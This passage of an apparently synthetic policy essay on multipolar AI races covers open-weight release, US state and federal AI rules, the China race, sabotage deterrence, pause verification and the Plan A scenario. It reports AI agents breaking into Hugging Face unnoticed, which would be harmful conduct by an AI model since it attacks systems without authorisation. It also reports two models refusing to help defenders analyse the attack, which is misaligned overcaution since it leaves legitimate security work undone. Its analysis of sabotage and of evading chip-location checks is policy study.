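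A single serious open-source bug also takes about two weeks to patch. If a partner found a flaw on the first day, a fix might be ready by the time the weights came out, but few users would have installed it. A staged release of three or four months would give partners time to find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes, and would let the developer cancel the release if the tests went badly. But the developer would lose much of its lead over other open models, and the wait would be pointless if a rival published sooner.

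### Open models as a tool of defence

Defenders can use open models too, and sometimes these are the only models that will help them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, they went unnoticed for five days and carried out 17,613 actions, according to ABI Research. Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack. Both refused, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

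Epoch AI noted at the time that no open model could match the leading closed ones at hacking. But GLM-5.2 was good enough to help a skilled team understand what had happened, so a defender doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. In an emergency, a company can also run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, not only the few organisations that closed developers select.

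Closed developers could remove part of this advantage. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the usual filters. A company approved before an attack could get help from the models during it. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains one piece of software may never apply, or may not qualify.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face had experts ready and could change its own systems at once, so its case supports Delangue only for similar organisations. A hospital could download the same model for free and still be unable to replace a scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates.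 Papadatos is probably right about the next few years, because the organisations least able to adapt are also among those where an attack can kill people.

### Several dangers at once

All of this assumes that dangers arrive slowly enough to deal with one at a time. If a new dangerous capability appears once a year and open models match it six months later, defenders have one danger to prepare for about half the time. If AI research speeds up and a new danger appears every month, but the buffer is still six months, the same programmers, officials and laboratories would have to prepare for six dangers at once.

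Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances in such a world. Her argument also covers only people who misuse AI. Societies have often faced criminals with better tools and have usually adapted after some damage. She is much less confident that they could adapt to machines that are smarter than people and pursue their own goals, which no society has faced before.

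## What can governments do if several developers arrive together?

A government's job is easier when a single company leads, because it only has to inspect, slow down or stop that company. If three domestic companies are level, one law can bind them all, and none of them loses ground to the others by obeying it. A foreign developer close behind is a harder problem because the government can't regulate it. The government has to stay ahead of that developer, threaten it or reach an agreement with the government that can regulate it.

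### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also earn over $500 million a year must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which public tests don't cover. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

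New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law, and both take effect at the start of 2027. New York has opened registration for large developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

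These laws can handle several leading developers at once, as long as they are large American companies. The laws don't depend on a long lead over foreign rivals, since reports and audits take up little of a developer's time. But they can't create much extra time for safety work. Under SB 53, California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but it can't halt a training run.

Foreign developers mostly escape state laws. California's SB 53 doesn't exempt them, and Z.ai's reported revenue of about $1 billion would put it above the law's revenue threshold, but its models may use too little computing in training to be covered. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations before the final stages of training, or a fifteenth of California's computing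 threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger, but better training methods will keep bringing capable models below any fixed threshold. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in America.

SB 53 also doesn't cover people who modify open weights. It applies only to developers who have used that much computing power themselves, and removing a model's refusals through further training takes a tiny fraction of it. Criminal law still applies to anyone who then uses the model to break into computers, but usually only after the damage is done.

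### The White House review

The federal government chose a voluntary system. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber skills. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

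In August, officials presented the details to AI companies. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. That probably includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. American open-weight models are exempt, though Xinhua reported that the government might review them later if their abilities increase sharply.

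The exemption makes some sense if open models stay well behind. Amazon Ergo trails the closed frontier by about six months, so the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities months before an American open one appears. Reviewing American open models would also put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which the review doesn't cover. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so reviewing open models before release would be safer, even if they are six months behind.

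Outsiders can't judge how well the review works. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that independent research centres with security clearances check the assessments.

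"Voluntary" may also be a little misleading. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak, and that the company had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. So the US government can act quickly against a closed American model, but it has no comparable power over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

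A 30-day review uses up about a third of a 93-day lead over foreign competitors, at least in public releases. It doesn't slow an intelligence explosion, because the developer can keep using the model for its own research while the government tests it.

### Staying ahead of China

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies need a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it hopes to secure mainly through tighter export controls and measures against distillation. Its main reason is that powerful AI could replace the people authoritarian governments need for surveillance and repression. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have been first to use it against foreign networks.

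The second reason is safety. Anthropic thinks that companies in a close race would skip tests and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%.

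This policy assumes a much longer lead than three to eight months, the range of most measurements in 2026. Even if the policy works, a lead over China creates time for safety only if the American companies don't use it up racing one another. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and its three best companies are level. Any company that pauses for six months falls six months behind the other two. Washington would have to slow all three to turn the national lead into extra safety work.

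Critics object that trying to stay ahead speeds up the race, because it gives China a reason to spend more and take more risks. Kokotajlo also argues, in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Anthropic's own complaints about distillation support his argument. If followers learn by copying the leader's models, a faster leader also gives them better models to copy.

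Anthropic replies that a large lead would give the United States more influence in safety talks with China. That is plausible, since a government that expects to lose has more to gain from a deal, but the one that expects to win also has less reason to offer it. Export controls that slow China without speeding up American research seem easier to defend than a general policy of going faster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

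In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper whose proposals on terrorism Toner criticised, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can prevent one another from seizing a decisive lead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

1. A state sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival may dominate everyone, and if it loses control, everyone may die.
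2. The state therefore has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. It starts with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If these fail, it can attack power supplies and data centres openly, and finally bomb them.
4. The rival expects all this and doesn't attempt to seize dominance in the first place.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas the threat of sabotage has to work before a rival's AI project is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this kind of deterrence already exists. To make it more stable, they want states to make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see enough to avoid false alarms.

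Close competition helps deterrence in one way, because a state only three months behind the leader has skilled AI hackers of its own and can recognise what the leader is doing. A state three years behind may not notice the danger or be able to do anything about it.

But sabotage is much less useful against several leading developers. If China has an 80% chance of disabling each of three American developers, and these chances are independent, it has only a 51% chance of disabling all three. Setting the leading company back two months gains China only one month if the next company is a month behind.

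Hidden projects weaken the threat further, because a state can't attack what it doesn't know about. A secret data centre would probably be much smaller than the known ones, so its project would normally be far behind. But if both sides destroyed each other's known data centres, the secret project might take the lead.

Spreading out the computing has a similar effect. If developers can train one model across many distant data centres, an attacker has to hit a large share of them. Copies of the weights can also be stored anywhere, so an attack mostly destroys the computers needed to run and improve the model.

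It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress by October 2026, and no government is known to have attacked its data centres in response. Each further increase may look equally undramatic. If the trigger stays vague, a state might attack a harmless project or wait until an attack no longer works. The threat of attack seems more useful for getting states to negotiate than for keeping the peace permanently.

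### What would a pause have to verify?

If rivals don't trust each other to keep to a pause, inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are being used only as their owners declare, and that no large undeclared ones exist.

To check the work a data centre declares, governments can compare its records with its computing capacity, rerun parts of the work and test the resulting models. Tracking chips from the factory looks like a more promising way to find undeclared data centres than searching for buildings, since many small data centres may be able to work as one. Chips could also help to prove where they are by using a secret key to answer coded signals, but somebody who extracted a chip's key could fake its location.

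These checks have drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, concedes that it would give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that secrets might leak during inspections, but argues that racing would be worse.

The number of states matters more than the number of companies, because each government can impose an agreement's rules on all its companies. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15%, according to CFR. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of that computing power. Each additional power that could build dangerous AI makes an agreement more fragile. If every member has a 5% chance of leaving each year, and one departure ends the agreement, it has a 36% chance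 of lasting ten years with two members and an 8% chance with five.

### How long could the leaders pause?

A pause by the leading developers alone would last only until another developer reached their level. Judging by release dates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could pause for about three months before Moonshot AI caught up. Counting from the end of training instead, they might have nearly seven months.

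Followers would probably slow down too, since they would have no newer models to distil and fewer new ideas to copy. The table uses the earlier lag formula to estimate how much this matters. The follower starts with a fifth of the leader's computing power and learns methods three months late. The hidden project belongs to a state that joined the pause but is cheating. It starts with the leader's current methods and 1.5% of the leader's computing power, but can't get more chips.

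| Who carries on | Growth in computing per year | Improvement in methods per year | Time to reach the paused level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 4 times | 3 times | 9 months |
| Follower | 4 times | 1.5 times | 13 months |
| Follower | 2 times | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Hidden project | None | 3 times | nearly 4 years |
| Hidden project | None | 1.5 times | about 10 years |

The year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work would be hard to get from an American pause unless export controls also held back Chinese developers. If China joined the agreement, the leading developers might have four to ten years before a hidden project caught up. The exact time would depend on how quickly the hidden project's methods improved, which inspectors can't measure directly.

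### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that they could trace 98.5% of chips. Only a few companies design and make advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much power as a city. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The hardware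 would take a year or two to develop.

China would have a reason to accept, because it is behind and the agreement would guarantee a tie. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop once AI was about as good as the best human experts, and use it for years of alignment research under tight security. Companies would keep training their own models and would have to publish their research.

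Plan A therefore aims for a multipolar transition. If the leading developers can't run an intelligence explosion or keep their methods secret, others will catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control all the most capable AI.

Because of this openness, a hidden project could read the published research too. *AI 2040* proposes slowing the search for better algorithms and relying mainly on more chips to improve AI. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms spread to hidden projects but chips don't. It also reports Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed in 2035, both sides could restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo answers that the sides should arrange for data centres built after the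 agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. This is close to mutual assured AI malfunction, except that the parties would agree on the trigger and the targets beforehand.

An alternative limits the number of chips and lets research on algorithms continue. In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one supporter of this version thought it could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. It leaves less hardware that could fuel a sudden advance, but it would fail early if somebody found a way to train superintelligence on modest hardware. Another critic thought such a discovery likely and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research. That would slow outsiders, but if the American and Chinese governments both learned the method, each could run such an AI without the other knowing.

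Plan A's best guess is that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, though this estimate is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the table above, the delay is that long only if methods improve slowly.

The agreement's starting date also matters. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects become much more dangerous if the agreement starts after AI can fully automate coding. In the scenario, it starts a year before that point. But in November the same group forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, so governments may already have missed the best time to start.

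Agreements also end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within about a decade, though it allows a longer pause if alignment remains unsolved. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that something like it happens, and Kokotajlo sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A lack of political will is probably a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

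### Pausing once one side is dominant

If rivals can't agree to a pause, governments could instead plan to stop once one state or coalition is strong enough to disarm everyone else. The usual excuse for continuing, that a rival would otherwise get there first, would no longer apply.

The case for this is partly that a balance between hostile powers with ever better AI can't last forever, so somebody will eventually dominate, by agreement or by war. The dominant side would need AI good enough to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. This is a narrower task than designing a superintelligence that shares human values, so it would be reckless to move straight on to superintelligence. People who make this argument generally still prefer an earlier pause.

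The plan is sensible as a last resort, but it is poorly suited to a close race. If the leaders stay within a few months of one another, nobody may become dominant until AI is too powerful to control or there has been a war. AI that can police the whole world also has to be very trustworthy, even if its instructions are simple. And the winners would have enormous power, no rivals to restrain them and many reasons to keep using it.

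Nobody may have to win, either. In the early 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in catastrophe or under a world government unless something unforeseen happened. But the nuclear powers lived with an uneasy balance for decades. AI could upset that balance more easily than nuclear weapons did, because it keeps improving. Still, Russell's failed prediction is a good reason for governments not to plan only for dominance.

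### One project or several?

Governments could also reduce the number of developers by merging them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project under the direct control of the US government continually check whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it isn't. A single project could stop without worrying about domestic competitors, and security staff would have fewer places to protect.

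The main benefit of a merger would be combining the companies' existing chips and researchers, not raising money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output, which would be about $122 billion today, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. Private investors already put $109 billion into American AI in 2024.

Several companies under common rules could get most of the safety benefits of a single project. If the government sets one limit for all of them and can inspect their internal models, no company gains by exceeding it. Plan A would also have AI systems from different companies and countries monitor one another, which a single project can't do as well. But inspectors have to understand several organisations, and one missed violation can restart the race.

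| | One national project | Several companies under common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Race among domestic companies | Ends | Continues below a shared limit |
| Who can order a pause | The project's leaders | The regulator, if it can inspect every company |
| Control of the best AI | One chain of command | Several companies |
| Lead needed over foreign rivals | At least as long as any pause | The same, unless the rivals accept the limit too |

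A single national project is the better choice if a government has only weeks to act and no working inspection system. If it has a year or more to prepare, common rules look safer, because merging the developers increases the danger of a coup or of one group keeping control permanently.

A merger could also alarm other countries. China might see a secret American project with most of the world's chips as a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage. A joint American and Chinese project would avoid this, but each government would still have to check that the other wasn't running a separate project at home. They could use the same inspections to supervise their existing companies without merging them.
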